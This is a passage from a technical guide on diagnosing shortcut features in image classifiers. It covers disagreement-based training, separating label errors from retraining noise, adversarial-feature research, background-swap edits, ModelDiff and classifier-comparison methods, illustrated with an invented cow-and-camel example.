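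The best network can also depend on the unlabelled data. Benoit and colleagues built a task with two shortcuts, one that a simple feedforward network tended to learn and one that a ResNet did. When the unlabelled images always contradicted the first shortcut, D-BAT scored 89.2% with the feedforward network and 56.7% with the ResNet. When they always contradicted the second, the scores were 55.4% and 77.0%. D-BAT's second model is useful only if the first has learned a shortcut that the unlabelled data contradicts often enough.

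### Lost accuracy and wrong guesses

Training models to disagree can make them less accurate without making them abandon the shortcut. Scimeca and colleagues tried five disagreement losses on their ensembles of 100 networks, using real images with new combinations of features. The loss based on DivDis moved 14% of the networks away from colour, 6% away from ethnicity and none away from pale skin. On the coloured shapes, average accuracy on familiar data fell from 100% to 82%. The most effective loss for the first set of faces moved 38% of the networks away from ethnicity, and accuracy fell from 92% to 85%.

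Even a few networks that use another feature can expose a shortcut, because they will disagree with the rest when the correlation breaks. As with any panel, an engineer should first discard models whose held-out accuracy is much lower than the rest, especially with D-BAT. On the ordinary version of Waterbirds, Daniels and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 60.2% for D-BAT and 84.7% for ordinary training, whereas Pagliardini and colleagues had reported 88.7% for D-BAT. Different ways of choosing the settings may explain part of the gap between the two D-BAT results.

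Unlabelled shifted data is sometimes hard to collect. Scimeca and colleagues replaced it with images from a diffusion model, which they trained on the same correlated data as the classifiers. When they stopped its training at the right point, the diffusion model produced some combinations of features that the training data lacked. Training classifiers to disagree on these images moved up to 11% of the networks away from relying on colour and up to 23% away from relying on ethnicity, somewhat fewer than with real images. When they trained the diffusion model for too long, it reproduced the original correlation and the images lost most of their benefit.

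A wrong guess about the mix rate is harder to notice. The engineer cannot measure the mix rate directly without knowing what the competing features are, which is usually what the method is supposed to reveal. Daniels and colleagues suggest training ACE with several lower bounds on the mix rate and comparing the loss on held-out data. The loss should stay about the same until the bound exceeds the true mix rate, then rise because the heads have to disagree on inputs where the features agree. In their tests, this signal was very strong on artificial images and moderately strong on realistic ones. However, they chose the cutoff for an acceptable loss after seeing the true mix rates and test results, and the search requires many training runs.

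If an engineer can do only one run, a low bound is safer, because too high a bound trains the heads to give wrong answers. If the mix rate is zero, no setting helps, because any disagreement that training produces must come from something other than the two features.

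## Telling errors from features used differently

Comparing recipes, or training models to disagree, produces a set of inputs that the models label differently. Only some of these disagreements point to a shortcut. Others come from retraining noise, wrong or ambiguous labels in the dataset, or isolated errors, which are mistakes by one recipe that have little to do with its other mistakes. Each cause has a test that helps distinguish it from the others.

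| Cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| **Retraining noise** | Train each recipe again with new seeds | The answer changes within a recipe |
| **Wrong or ambiguous label** | Have several people relabel the input without seeing the predictions | They reject the original label, accept more than one or cannot agree |
| **Isolated error** | Look for a property that the remaining cases share | The input has little in common with the others |
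| **Feature used differently** | Check the shared property on fresh data | The recipes disagree again on new inputs with that property |

It makes sense to try retraining before relabelling, because retraining is automatic and relabelling takes people's time. In an invented example, an engineer uses two recipes, with five random seeds each, to train ten models that sort photographs of animals into ten classes. The engineer then runs all ten models on 10,000 new labelled photographs. On 800 of them, at least one model from the first recipe gives a different label from at least one model from the second.

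### Repeating with new seeds

On 500 of the 800 photographs, the label changes with the seed for at least one recipe. On the other 300, all five runs of the first recipe give one label and all five runs of the second give another.

Five seeds are enough to make such a clean split unlikely by chance. Suppose a photograph is a toss-up between "cow" and "camel" for every run of both recipes. With n seeds per recipe, the chance that each recipe is unanimous and the two contradict each other is

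2 × (1/2)^(2n)

The chance that a toss-up looks like a stable disagreement is 12.5% with two seeds, 3.1% with three and 0.2% with five, so five seeds would produce about one such case among 500 toss-ups. The engineer can conclude that the 300 stable cases come from a difference between the recipes, but doesn't yet know what that difference is.

The 500 unstable cases may not all be noise, because some runs of a single recipe can use a shortcut that others don't. The engineer can check whether errors on different cases tend to occur in the same runs. With ordinary retraining noise, they don't. In Jordan's 60,000 runs, one CIFAR-10 photograph was labeled correctly 36.2% of the time and another 60.7%. If the errors were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Only five pairs of images in the test set departed from independence by more than 2%.

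There are 15 ways to divide five runs into two groups. If one division accounts for most of the photographs on which runs of the same recipe disagree, the engineer should first check that no run trained badly, then search those photographs for a shortcut. This pattern is less reliable evidence of a shortcut when the networks have not finished training, because Jordan found that the errors of such networks tend to occur together.

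### Relabelling without the predictions

The engineer next asks five people to label the 300 stable photographs without seeing the original labels or the models' answers. Their labels reveal that 60 of the photographs were originally mislabeled or fit several classes or none. The engineer sets these aside because their original labels can't show which recipe was right.

A wrong label on a test photograph misleads the engineer about which model made the mistake, but it cannot make two models disagree, since they never see it. Similar mistakes in the training data can cause disagreement if one recipe learns to reproduce them and the other doesn't. Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, found signs of this on ImageNet. On images whose labels people had corrected, larger networks matched the original, wrong labels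 more often than smaller networks did, and the corrected labels less often.

Northcutt and colleagues found the wrong labels with a method called confident learning, which compares each label with a model's predictions. It first estimates how often images with one label really belong to another class, and uses this to decide how many images to flag. It then ranks the images by

p(given label) − highest p(any other label)

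and flags those with the lowest values. If a model gives a photograph labelled "cow" a 5% probability of being a cow and a 90% probability of being a camel, the value is −0.85. Five online workers then looked at each flagged example. Northcutt and colleagues counted the label as wrong if fewer than three of the five accepted it. The table shows the results for five of the ten datasets they studied.

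| Dataset | Flagged | Confirmed by people | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CIFAR-10 (photographs)** | 275 | 54 | 20% |
| **CIFAR-100 (photographs)** | 2,235 | 585 | 26% |
| **ImageNet (photographs)** | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% |
| **IMDB (film reviews)** | 1,310 | 725 | 55% |
| **AudioSet (sound clips)** | 307 | 275 | 90% |

Across all ten datasets, the workers confirmed 51% of the flagged errors on average. On ImageNet, a majority chose the model's suggested label alone for 1,428 images, about a quarter of those flagged. A majority saw both classes in another 597 images and neither in 293, and the workers reached no majority on 598. *Confident Learning* (2019) reports a similar check on ImageNet's training images, in which 58% of 500 flagged images had a wrong label, several valid labels or a problem with the classes themselves.

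The 2,524 ImageNet labels that the workers upheld matter just as much in a search for shortcuts, because they belong to images that a model confidently got wrong. The difficult cases include a close-up of part of an old sewing machine and an aeroplane seen from inside the cockpit. A correctly labelled cow on sand would be flagged in the same way if the model relied on the background. Automatically deleting every flagged image would therefore remove the examples on which the shortcut fails. Using more models doesn't remove this risk. *Automated Cleanup of the ImageNet Dataset* (2021) argues that a new label is more likely to be right the more models predict it, but models that share a shortcut will predict the same wrong label.

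### How common label problems are

To know whether label problems explain the disagreements, the engineer also has to know how common such problems are in the other photographs. They are very common in ImageNet, and the estimates have grown as people have looked more closely. *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020) reports that no annotator selected the official label for 150 of 10,000 images, or 1.5%. Northcutt and colleagues put the error rate at about 6%, a lower bound because people checked only the flagged images. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) cites a review in which researchers and ecologists checked 13,450 images, mostly of wild animals, and found that 12% of the labels were wrong, and more than 90% in some classes.

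Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, re-examined all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with seven trained annotators. About 12% had a wrong label, 33.3% had more than one valid label, and 3.8% showed nothing from any of the 1,000 classes. Earlier re-examinations had found several valid labels in only 11% to 22% of images. Part of the difference comes from the instructions. The annotators were at first supposed to mark every visible object, including some only a few dozen pixels wide. Their answers then depended on how hard each person looked, so the group changed the rule to objects that stand out on first viewing. An earlier partial study by the same group, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), found several valid labels in about 40% of the images from 625 classes.

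At rates like these, 60 problem cases in 300 photographs may not be unusual. The engineer can check by mixing in 300 random photographs on which all ten models agree. If 36 of those also have label problems, then about 36 of the 60 would probably have had them anyway, and only the other 24 or so suggest a connection with the disagreement. The extra photographs also keep the annotators from assuming that every picture is disputed.

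Label problems may be even more common in shifted data. Volkov and colleagues counted how often two very different models agreed on an answer that contradicted the label, as a share of all the images on which the models agreed. The rate was 5.3% on ImageNet with the new labels and 9.0% on ObjectNet, and they attributed the increase to mislabelled ObjectNet images. This assumes that the models are equally reliable on both datasets. A shortcut that both models use would also raise the rate, so people would have to look at the ObjectNet images to find out how much of the increase comes from the labels.

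### Why the annotators should not see the predictions

In both large ImageNet studies, the annotators could see a model's predictions. Northcutt's workers chose between the given label, the model's suggestion, both and neither. Volkov's annotators saw a model's top 20 predictions, which helped them notice objects and keep track of 1,000 classes, but Volkov and colleagues warn that such predictions may bias people towards certain labels. In their earlier case study, annotators saw difficult images on which the language model GPT-4o disagreed with them, and about half the time they adopted its label or added it to their own. The model may have been right in all those cases, or the annotators may sometimes have deferred to it. The study's results fit either explanation.

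An engineer can get the benefits of both approaches by asking people for a blind label first, then showing them the models' answers in random order and recording any changes to the label. The engineer should use the blind labels to decide which recipe was right. The changes can reveal objects that people had overlooked.

Adding annotators reduces careless mistakes but not mistakes that most people would make. One ImageNet photograph was labeled "Saharan horned viper" but showed a sidewinder, a snake that looks almost identical to non-experts. Volkov and colleagues identified the snake by tracing the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah. They also cite earlier work in which one expert's label was better than the average of ten online workers' labels when the classes were hard to tell apart.

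The annotation form should also let people mark a picture as fitting several classes or none. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial Stimuli*, generated images of digits that made pairs of models give confident, conflicting answers. They showed 720 of these images and 100 ordinary ones to 30 people, who rated separately how likely each of the ten digits was to be present. Some images were ambiguous to people. When both models were ordinary classifiers, the image often looked like no digit, so people's ratings contradicted both models. A form that asked people to choose between the two models' answers would not have recorded this.

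In some of the 60 photographs the engineer set aside, the two recipes may still be using a feature differently. If a photograph shows a cow and a dog, one recipe may label the larger animal and the other may label the one nearer the centre. Such photographs can't show that either recipe is wrong, but they are worth including in a search for properties the disagreements share.

### Looking for a property the cases share

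The remaining 240 photographs have clear labels, but the classifiers trained with one recipe consistently predict a different label, or those trained with both recipes do so in different ways. In 180 of these photographs, the animal stands against a background unusual for its species, such as sand for a cow. The other 60 have nothing visible in common.

The engineer first has to check how common such backgrounds are among all 10,000 photographs. If three-quarters of them had unusual backgrounds, chance would produce 180 out of the 240 disputed photographs. If only 500 did, chance would produce about 12. The recipes would then consistently disagree on 36% of the photographs with unusual backgrounds and on 0.6% of the rest, a difference far too large to be a coincidence. Someone who doesn't know which photographs are disputed should judge the backgrounds, because it is easy to find a background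 unusual after learning that a model got the picture wrong.

Smaller patterns are much less trustworthy, especially after a long search. Suppose the engineer checks the 60 unexplained photographs for 200 unrelated properties, such as blur, shadows, a fence or a second animal, each of which occurs in a tenth of all photographs. A property will occur in six of the 60 on average, but by chance alone about three of the 200 will occur in 12 or more. Each of those would look significant if tested alone. To correct for the search, the engineer can divide the usual 5% threshold by 200. A property would then have to occur in at least 16 of the 60 photographs to count as significant.

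Fresh data gives a more convincing test, because the engineer can name one property in advance and check only that. If disagreement is really connected with unusual backgrounds, another 10,000 photographs from the same source should again show stable disagreement on about a third of those with unusual backgrounds. If the pattern was an accident of the first collection, disagreement should be about as common on those photographs as on the rest. Training new models from different seeds for this test also guards against a pattern that depends on the ten original models.

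In the ImageNet re-examination, Volkov and colleagues marked 284 single-label images in which a person has to read text to identify the object. They had introduced this category to settle recurring labelling questions, so they didn't find it by searching through model errors. Qwen3-VL, a model trained on images and language, labelled 92% of these images correctly, compared with 76% of all single-label images. EfficientNetV2, a network trained on images with class labels, labelled 82% of them correctly, compared with 89% of all single-label images. The two models very probably differ in how well they use written text.

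If the pattern holds up on fresh data, the engineer can conclude that the recipes respond differently to something that comes with an unusual background. It could be the background itself, the lighting, the camera or the distance to the animal. To tell these apart, the engineer has to change one feature while keeping the others the same.

### Disagreement that one model can predict

The 60 unexplained photographs may have something in common that people haven't noticed, rather than being isolated errors. One way to look for it is to train a small model to predict which inputs will cause disagreement. Ma, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* that disagreement can be partly predicted from a single model's internal representation.

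They measured disagreement by comparing which images each model treats as similar. For every test image, they found the 50 ImageNet training images with the most similar representations in one model, and did the same for each of the others. The agreement score is

NA(x) = average over the other models of (neighbours in common) / 50

If the first model shares 20 neighbours with the second and 10 with the third, the score is 0.3. A small network then had to predict this score from the first model's representation alone. With CLIP, DINOv2 and a vision transformer trained on labelled images, its predictions correlated with the true scores at 0.71 to 0.75, depending on which model supplied the representation.

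Part of this success is unsurprising, since the score uses the first model's own neighbours. When Ma and colleagues used CLIP's representation to predict agreement among three other models, the correlation fell to 0.58, or about a third of the variation. It also weakened on shifted data, to 0.51 on drawings and other artistic versions of ImageNet classes and 0.39 on very noisy images.

These scores compare neighbours rather than labels, and two models can organise images differently but still give the same answer. Across nine datasets, predicted disagreement correlated only weakly with the error of classifiers built on CLIP (average rank correlation 0.21). Still, the result shows that some images tend to divide models in general. If a small model could predict which photographs would be among the 60, this would be evidence against purely isolated errors, but the photographs might only be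 unusual or difficult. To support a claim about a particular feature, the predictions would have to do better than a general measure of difficulty.

### Patterns that people cannot see

A feature can also be invisible to people and still predict the label. Golan and colleagues imagine a network that separates pets from wild animals by traces the camera leaves in the image. Owners usually photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras. The network would do well on ordinary test photographs, and someone looking at its mistakes might see nothing they have in common.

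In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) showed experimentally that standard datasets contain such patterns. An adversarial example is an input altered, usually too slightly for people to notice, so that a model gives the wrong answer. Many researchers had regarded these failures as flaws in the models. Ilyas and colleagues tested whether the alterations carry information about the real classes.

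1. They trained an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10.
2. They altered each training image slightly until the classifier gave it a different class, such as "frog" for a dog. To a person, the picture still showed the same dog.
3. They changed the label to match, so the dog now had the label "frog".
4. They trained a new classifier on these apparently mislabelled images and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

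When they chose the new classes at random, the second classifier labelled 63.3% of the ordinary photographs correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and normal training gave 95.3%. In a stricter version, they always changed each class to the same other class, so all dogs were relabelled as frogs. A network that learned the visible shape of a dog from this data would call every real dog a frog. The classifier still got 43.7% of ordinary photographs right, so it must have learned from the tiny alterations. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

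Ilyas and colleagues describe the result in terms of useful and robust features. In a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature f is useful if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

for some ρ above zero, which means that it tends to point to the right class. It is robust if it remains useful after the worst alteration δ from a permitted set:

E[ min over δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

for some γ above zero. A useful feature that fails the second condition is non-robust. Because such features belong to the data, separately trained networks tend to learn the same ones, and this would explain why an alteration that fools one network often fools others.

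### Replies to the experiment

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, questioned how much of the accuracy came from invisible features, since the alterations might contain faint traces of visible ones. If a feature has the value 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and each alteration moves it by 0.1 towards the new label, a classifier can learn which direction goes with which label even though no picture changes noticeably. Goh calculated that such traces could explain at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in a test with random labels. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept this for random labels but note that the stricter version of the test rules it out, because its visible features point to the wrong class too strongly for a small alteration to reverse them.

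Eric Wallace suggested that the second classifier was merely copying the first through its labels. Engstrom and colleagues replied that copying features was what they meant. If a model associates green backgrounds with frogs and labels a horse on grass "frog", a new model trained on that label can learn the same association. The association helps the new model classify real photographs only because green backgrounds predict frogs in the dataset.

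*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) is the most useful reply for interpreting disagreements. Nakkiran looked for alterations that changed one network's prediction but not those of ten others trained from different starting weights. These alterations changed a newly trained network's prediction only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary adversarial alterations. A new classifier trained on them also learned nothing about the real classes. In the stricter version of the experiment, its accuracy on ordinary photographs was 2.5%, compared with 23.7% when Nakkiran used ordinary adversarial alterations. Some adversarial examples therefore exploit predictive features of the data, while others exploit flaws in one particular network. Engstrom and colleagues agree, and say they never meant to claim that all adversarial examples come from features.

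Crawford and colleagues measured this distinction by checking how much each alteration to an image changed the average output of four copies of the network trained with different seeds, relative to the usual difference between the two classes. Of the smallest alterations that fooled the original network, 64% changed the copies' average output by less than a tenth of that difference, compared with only 0.2% of the largest. The researchers conclude that errors and features used differently probably lie on a spectrum.

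Training with new seeds also helps separate flaws from features here. In the invented example, the five runs of each recipe agreed with one another on each of the 60 unexplained photographs, so a flaw in one network can't be the reason. The cause must be something the runs of a recipe share. It could be an accident, such as a mislabeled training image that closely resembles the photograph, or a pattern in the pixels that one recipe uses and the other ignores. The engineer can only report these cases as unexplained.

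### Features, noise and artefacts

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023), which disputes the view of Ilyas and colleagues, describes the invisible patterns as noise-like and meaningless to people. But a pattern may be meaningless to people for different reasons. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) distinguishes small patterns that are bound up with visible features from independent ones that come from how the dataset was made. The fine texture of fur would be an example of the first kind, because it appears wherever the animal does. Traces of a camera would be an example of the second, and they may change when a different photographer takes the pictures.

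According to a philosophical argument about these experiments, a predictive pattern may also be an artefact, a systematic pattern that arises when an instrument interacts with the world, rather than a property of the object or random noise. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes, and a listener who didn't know about the Doppler effect might think the horn itself had changed. Someone who understands the effect can use it to measure speed, as weather radar does. On this view, researchers should learn where the patterns that networks find come from before discarding them or relying on them.

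Whether an artefact counts as an error can depend on the task. When engineers add smooth waves to approximate a signal that jumps suddenly, the result overshoots next to the jump. In a heartbeat recording, the overshoot could help to locate each beat, but it would give a false reading of the voltage, which matters for setting a pacemaker.

The argument is a reason to look for the same pattern with several methods, since an artefact of one method is less likely to appear in the others. Similarly, if we compare recipes and only one type of network responds to a pattern, that network may have created it. This comparison works less well for spurious features of the data, such as a green background, because they are really there and every recipe can learn them.

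The data alone can't show which patterns will last. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this with the invented colour "grue", meaning green before some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. W. V. Quine proposed that people prefer green because evolution shaped human perception around features that were reliable for our ancestors. This gives some reason to trust features that people recognise, but it doesn't make the others unreliable. Some feathers, for example, have colour contrasts that birds can see but most people can't.

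### When a different answer is an error

Some disagreements remain even when everything relevant is visible in the picture. Volkov and colleagues note that an ImageNet label usually reflects the search term that found the image, which often doesn't name the most prominent object. One photograph labelled "computer mouse" also shows a desk, a keyboard and a mobile phone. A classifier that outputs "desk" is marked wrong on the standard test, even though the photograph does show a desk. The annotators also had to decide whether a toy gun counts as a gun, and whether a television reflected in a mirror counts as a television. Volkov and colleagues recorded toys and reflections as separate attributes, so users of the dataset can treat them as their task requires.

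Whether a feature is spurious can depend on the purpose of the label. For example, a shop that wants to sort photographs of its stock has no reason to object if a classifier uses the text on the packaging. If the shop instead wants to check that each bottle's contents match its packaging, the text becomes a shortcut, and a model that ignores it may be the better choice even if it scores lower on ordinary photographs.

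Whether a feature causes errors also depends on where the classifier is used. A classifier that relies on traces left by the camera could correctly sort an archive of pets and wild animals for years, as long as the photographs keep coming from the same sources. In an app for zoo visitors, where nearly every picture comes from a phone, the same classifier would mistake lions for pets because it associates phone pictures with pets.

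The same two questions determine how the engineer should interpret the 180 photographs with unusual backgrounds. If the labels are meant to record species and the classifier will run on farms where animals stand on all kinds of ground, a recipe that relies on the background has learned a spurious feature. If the labels are meant to record habitat, the spurious feature is the animal, and the recipe that relies on it is the one at fault.

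## Identifying the feature behind a disagreement

In the invented example, 180 photographs show animals on unusual ground, and the two recipes give them stable but different labels. To test whether the ground causes the difference, the engineer changes only the ground and counts how often each recipe's label changes.

### Swapping the background

The engineer cuts out each animal and pastes it onto a background that is usual for its species, so a cow photographed on sand now stands in a pasture. All ten models, five from recipe A and five from recipe B, then label the edited photographs. A recipe's answer counts as changed if at least three of its five models give a new label. The answer changes in 150 of the 180 photographs for recipe A and in 10 for recipe B, which suggests that A's models rely on the background and B's mostly don't.

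However, cutting and pasting also removes shadows and leaves faint edges around the animal. Because the engineer chose photographs on which the recipes disagree, many may be close calls for one recipe, and almost any edit could change its answer. The engineer therefore needs control edits, which use the same tools but change something else.

| Edit | A changes | B changes | What the edit tests |
|---|---|---|---|
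| **Move the animal to its usual ground** | 150 | 10 | Whether the recipe follows the background |
| **Move it to another patch of the same kind of ground** | 12 | 9 | The effect of cutting and pasting |
| **Keep the ground, but replace the animal with a species that usually stands there** | 15 | 168 | Whether the recipe follows the animal |
| **Keep the scene, but change the brightness** | 8 | 6 | Whether lighting explains the result |

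Moving a cow from one stretch of sand to another changes 12 of A's answers. Pasting alone causes those changes, so the background accounts for about 138 of the 150 changes, or 77% of the photographs. For B, the same subtraction leaves one photograph. If moving the cow between stretches of sand had changed 140 of A's answers, the engineer could conclude only that A is sensitive to pasted pictures.

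The new labels also have to be the ones the guess implies. If A labelled a cow on sand "camel", it should label the same cow "cow" on grass. A switch to "horse" would suggest that the edit had merely made the picture harder to classify. People who haven't seen the predictions should also label the edited pictures, to confirm that the animal is still recognisable.

Another useful test is to run the swap in reverse on photographs that nobody selected for disagreement. The engineer can take ordinary pictures of cows on grass, which both recipes label correctly, and move the cows to sand. If A now labels them "camel" and B still labels them "cow", the result doesn't depend on how the engineer chose the 180 photographs.

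Narrower edits can show which part of the background matters. For example, tinting the sand green but keeping its texture tests colour alone. The 30 photographs in which A kept its answer on the usual ground need a different explanation, and the engineer should report them separately.

### Comparing the training examples behind each prediction

A background is easy to notice, but other features are harder to guess. *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) looks for them by comparing which training examples most influence the predictions of models trained with each training recipe. For a picture of a cow on a beach, a model that uses shape should depend on training pictures of cows in a similar pose, while a model that uses the background should depend on pictures of sand.

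Their method has five steps.

1. Train many models with each recipe on random subsets of the training data, and record each model's output on every test image.
2. For each test image, fit a linear formula that predicts the output from which training examples the subset contained. This gives every training example a weight.
3. Scale each list of weights to length one, and remove from A's list the part that points in the same direction as B's.
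4. Find the main directions of variation in what remains, and collect the test images that line up best with each direction.
5. Look at each collection, guess what its images share, and test the guess by adding that feature to other images.

If θ_A and θ_B are the two scaled lists of weights for one test image, the third step computes

θ_A − (θ_A · θ_B) θ_B

Suppose the test image is a cow on a beach and there are only two training examples, a cow in a similar pose and a camel on sand. Recipe A's weights on these examples are 0.6 and −0.8, so the camel picture makes A less likely to predict "cow". Recipe B's weights are 1 and 0. Subtracting the projection of A's weights onto B's leaves 0 and −0.8, which shows that only A uses the camel picture.

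An edit passes the final test if, on average, it greatly changes the output for some class in models trained with one recipe but barely changes it in models trained with the other. Adversarial edits could pass this test without explaining anything, so Shah and colleagues also require the edit to correspond to a feature that occurs naturally in the data and means something to people.

They tried the method on three pairs of recipes. The first pair used animal photographs from ImageNet and differed in data augmentation, which randomly flips and crops the training images. The second used Waterbirds and differed in ImageNet pretraining. The third used CIFAR-10 and differed in learning rate and batch size. The table shows how much each added feature changed the average confidence in a class, in percentage points.

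| Feature added to the images | Class | Effect on each recipe |
|---|---|---|
| **Spider web, 30% opacity** | Spider | +11 with augmentation, +1 without |
| **Yellow polka dots, 30% opacity** | Salamander | +14 with augmentation, +2 without |
| **Yellow square, 40 pixels** | Land bird | −4 with pretraining, +12 without |
| **Human face in the background** | Land bird | Up to +4 with pretraining, no significant change without |
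| **Black-and-white patch, 6 pixels** | Dog | +14 with the low learning rate and large batches, +9 with the high rate and small batches |
| **High-contrast rectangles, 8 pixels** | Truck | +7 with the low learning rate and large batches, +2 with the high rate and small batches |

Stronger or larger versions of these edits widened the gaps. The more accurate recipe sometimes had the shortcut. Augmentation raised accuracy from 81% to 89% but made the models rely more on spider webs. Pretraining raised accuracy on Waterbirds from 63.9% to 89.1% and removed the link between the color yellow and land birds, but introduced a weaker link between faces and land birds.

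Most of these effects are modest. A rise of a few points in confidence will rarely change a label, and the black-and-white patch affected models from both recipes, only to different degrees. Someone also has to guess the shared feature, although software can help. When Shah and colleagues used CLIP to caption the two groups of bird pictures, it produced "yellow", "canary" and "lemon" for one group and "florists", "florist" and "faces" for the other.

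ModelDiff can find differences that don't show up as disagreement. Shah and colleagues repeated the analysis using only images that models from the two recipes labeled the same way, and found similar directions. Training all the models for the first step takes the most computation, though using a tenth as many gave similar results.

### Matching features inside the networks

An engineer can also look for the difference in the models' internal activations. Individual neurons in two networks don't correspond to one another, so this requires a way to match features across models. Jiang and colleagues built such a method for the experiments on disagreement and error described earlier. They trained 20 ResNet-18 networks, each on 45,000 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images, and the networks' accuracy averaged 84.5%.

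For each network, they recorded the activations just before the final layer on all the test images and found the 50 directions in which these varied most. They then compared every direction in one network with every direction in another. If v and w are an image's positions along two such directions, μ_v and μ_w their averages and σ_v and σ_w their standard deviations, the correlation is

ρ = E[ (v − μ_v)(w − μ_w) ] / (σ_v σ_w)

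Two directions counted as the same feature if the absolute value of their correlation was in the top 10% of all values. The sign didn't matter because the choice of which end of a direction is positive is arbitrary. A simple clustering algorithm sorted the 1,000 directions from the 20 networks into 680 groups, so many directions had no close match elsewhere. A similar threshold determined which images contained each feature. The result is a three-way table of networks, images and features, with a 1 in each cell where the network has learned the feature and the image contains it.

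Jiang and colleagues used this table to reach the earlier finding that networks sharing more features tend to share more errors. Pairs with few features in common varied widely in the proportion of errors they shared, but it was always at least about 35%. The pattern was stronger in a set of more than 20 models with different architectures. Results were similar for networks trained on only 10,000 images and for networks trained on photographs of house numbers.

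These results suggest that the matched features are related to the networks' predictions, but they don't show that any one of them causes an error. An engineer comparing recipes A and B could look for a group that appears in most runs of A and few runs of B, then view the images with the highest values for that group. The group has no name, so someone still has to interpret the images and test the interpretation with an edit.

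Internal comparisons can also show where in a network two models begin to differ. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, compared the ten McCoy BERT models that did best on sentences with overlapping words with the ten that did worst. They joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another and measured accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs. Joining the models at an early layer barely reduced accuracy. When the first model supplied more than about three-quarters of the layers, joining a good model to a bad one reduced accuracy significantly, while joining two from the same group still had almost no effect.

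The models therefore seem to build similar features at first and differ mainly in how their last layers use them. This test needed no examples that break the shortcut, so it is attractive when shifted data is scarce. However, Brown and colleagues already knew which group each model belonged to and didn't try to sort the models automatically.

### Asking a language model for a description

A language model can guess the feature behind a disagreement directly from the two classifiers' answers. In *VERBA*, Doda, Javaji and Zhu (2025) gave a language model a table of inputs with both classifiers' outputs and asked it to describe where and why the classifiers differed. To measure how informative the description was, they had a second language model use it, along with new inputs and one classifier's answers, to predict the other classifier's answers.

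The experiments tested pairs of small classifiers on three tabular datasets, about blood donors, diabetes and cars. The classifiers in each pair differed in accuracy by at most five percentage points but disagreed on 15% to 30% of inputs. The table shows the results for pairs that disagreed on 20% to 25% of the blood-donor data, with descriptions written by Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Type of classifier | Correct where the classifiers disagreed | Correct where they agreed |
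|---|---|---|
| **Logistic regression** | 64% | 83% |
| **Decision tree** | 70% | 83% |
| **Small neural network** | 66% | 86% |
| **Decision tree, with its rules included in the prompt** | 75% | 94% |

Overall accuracy is misleading here because someone who ignored the description and copied the first classifier's answers would be right on the 75% to 80% of inputs where the classifiers agree. The first three rows give an overall accuracy of about 79% to 82%, barely better than copying. The descriptions helped on the disputed inputs, where copying is always wrong, but caused mistakes where the classifiers agreed. Putting the trees' rules in the prompt raised overall accuracy to about 90%. Adding the internal weights of the other two types of classifier helped much less, usually by at most 3 to 5 points.

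Accuracy was lower on the car data, which has four classes. For decision trees, Gemini's descriptions led to correct predictions on 58% of the disputed inputs and 71% of the others.

In most of these pairs, the classifiers differed because Doda and colleagues had added random noise to their settings, so there was often no single feature to find. In a test closer to a search for a shortcut, they reversed the sign of a quarter of the values in one column of one classifier's training data. For logistic regression, descriptions by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet led to correct predictions on 82% and 88%, respectively, of the inputs where the classifiers disagreed. Newer language models would probably do better, but a good score shows only that a description predicts the classifiers' answers. A description based on sandy ground and one based on bright light might predict equally well if the two always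 occurred together.

### Making images that divide the models

If the available photographs don't separate two guesses, an engineer can generate images that do. Golan and colleagues call such images controversial stimuli, and made the conflicting digits described earlier by maximising a score. Suppose model A should see a 7 and model B a 3. The score of an image x is

c(x) = min { p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

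Here p_A(7) is the probability model A gives that the image contains a 7, and so on. The minimum is high only if all four numbers are high. If A gives 0.9 to a 7 and 0.1 to a 3, and B gives 0.8 to a 3 and 0.05 to a 7, the score is 0.8. The algorithm starts from random noise and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise the score. Golan and colleagues kept images that scored at least 0.75.

They compared nine digit classifiers, using 20 generated images for each of the 36 pairs. They measured how closely each model matched human perception by correlating its probabilities with ratings from 30 people. The best model had learned to generate images of each digit and classified a new image by how well each digit's generator explained it. Most ordinary classifiers, which learn only to assign labels, did significantly worse.

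A second experiment used seven CIFAR-10 classifiers and two groups of 30 people. Each group saw different generated images. The model that best predicted people's ratings was again one that learned what images look like as well as how to classify them. But on the generated images alone, its performance did not differ significantly from that of models trained to resist adversarial alterations. No model in either experiment predicted a person's ratings as well as the average of other people's ratings did.

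The ranking was different on real handwritten digits, where the ordinary classifiers predicted people's ratings better than the winning model did, so a standard test would have ranked the wrong models higher. But generated images can be so unlike real ones that a difference they reveal never matters in use. They are most useful for suggesting a feature to test. If the images that recipe A labels "camel" and recipe B labels "cow" show a cow's outline on a sandy texture, the engineer knows which swap to try.

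Golan and colleagues used only one trained copy of each model, so some of their images may depend on the quirks of a single training run. To compare training recipes A and B, an engineer could require each image to get one answer from every run of A and the other answer from every run of B. The method is also hard to apply to many classes. Ten digits give 90 ordered pairs of classes for each pair of models, while ImageNet's 1,000 classes give 999,000.

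### Which features win in text classifiers

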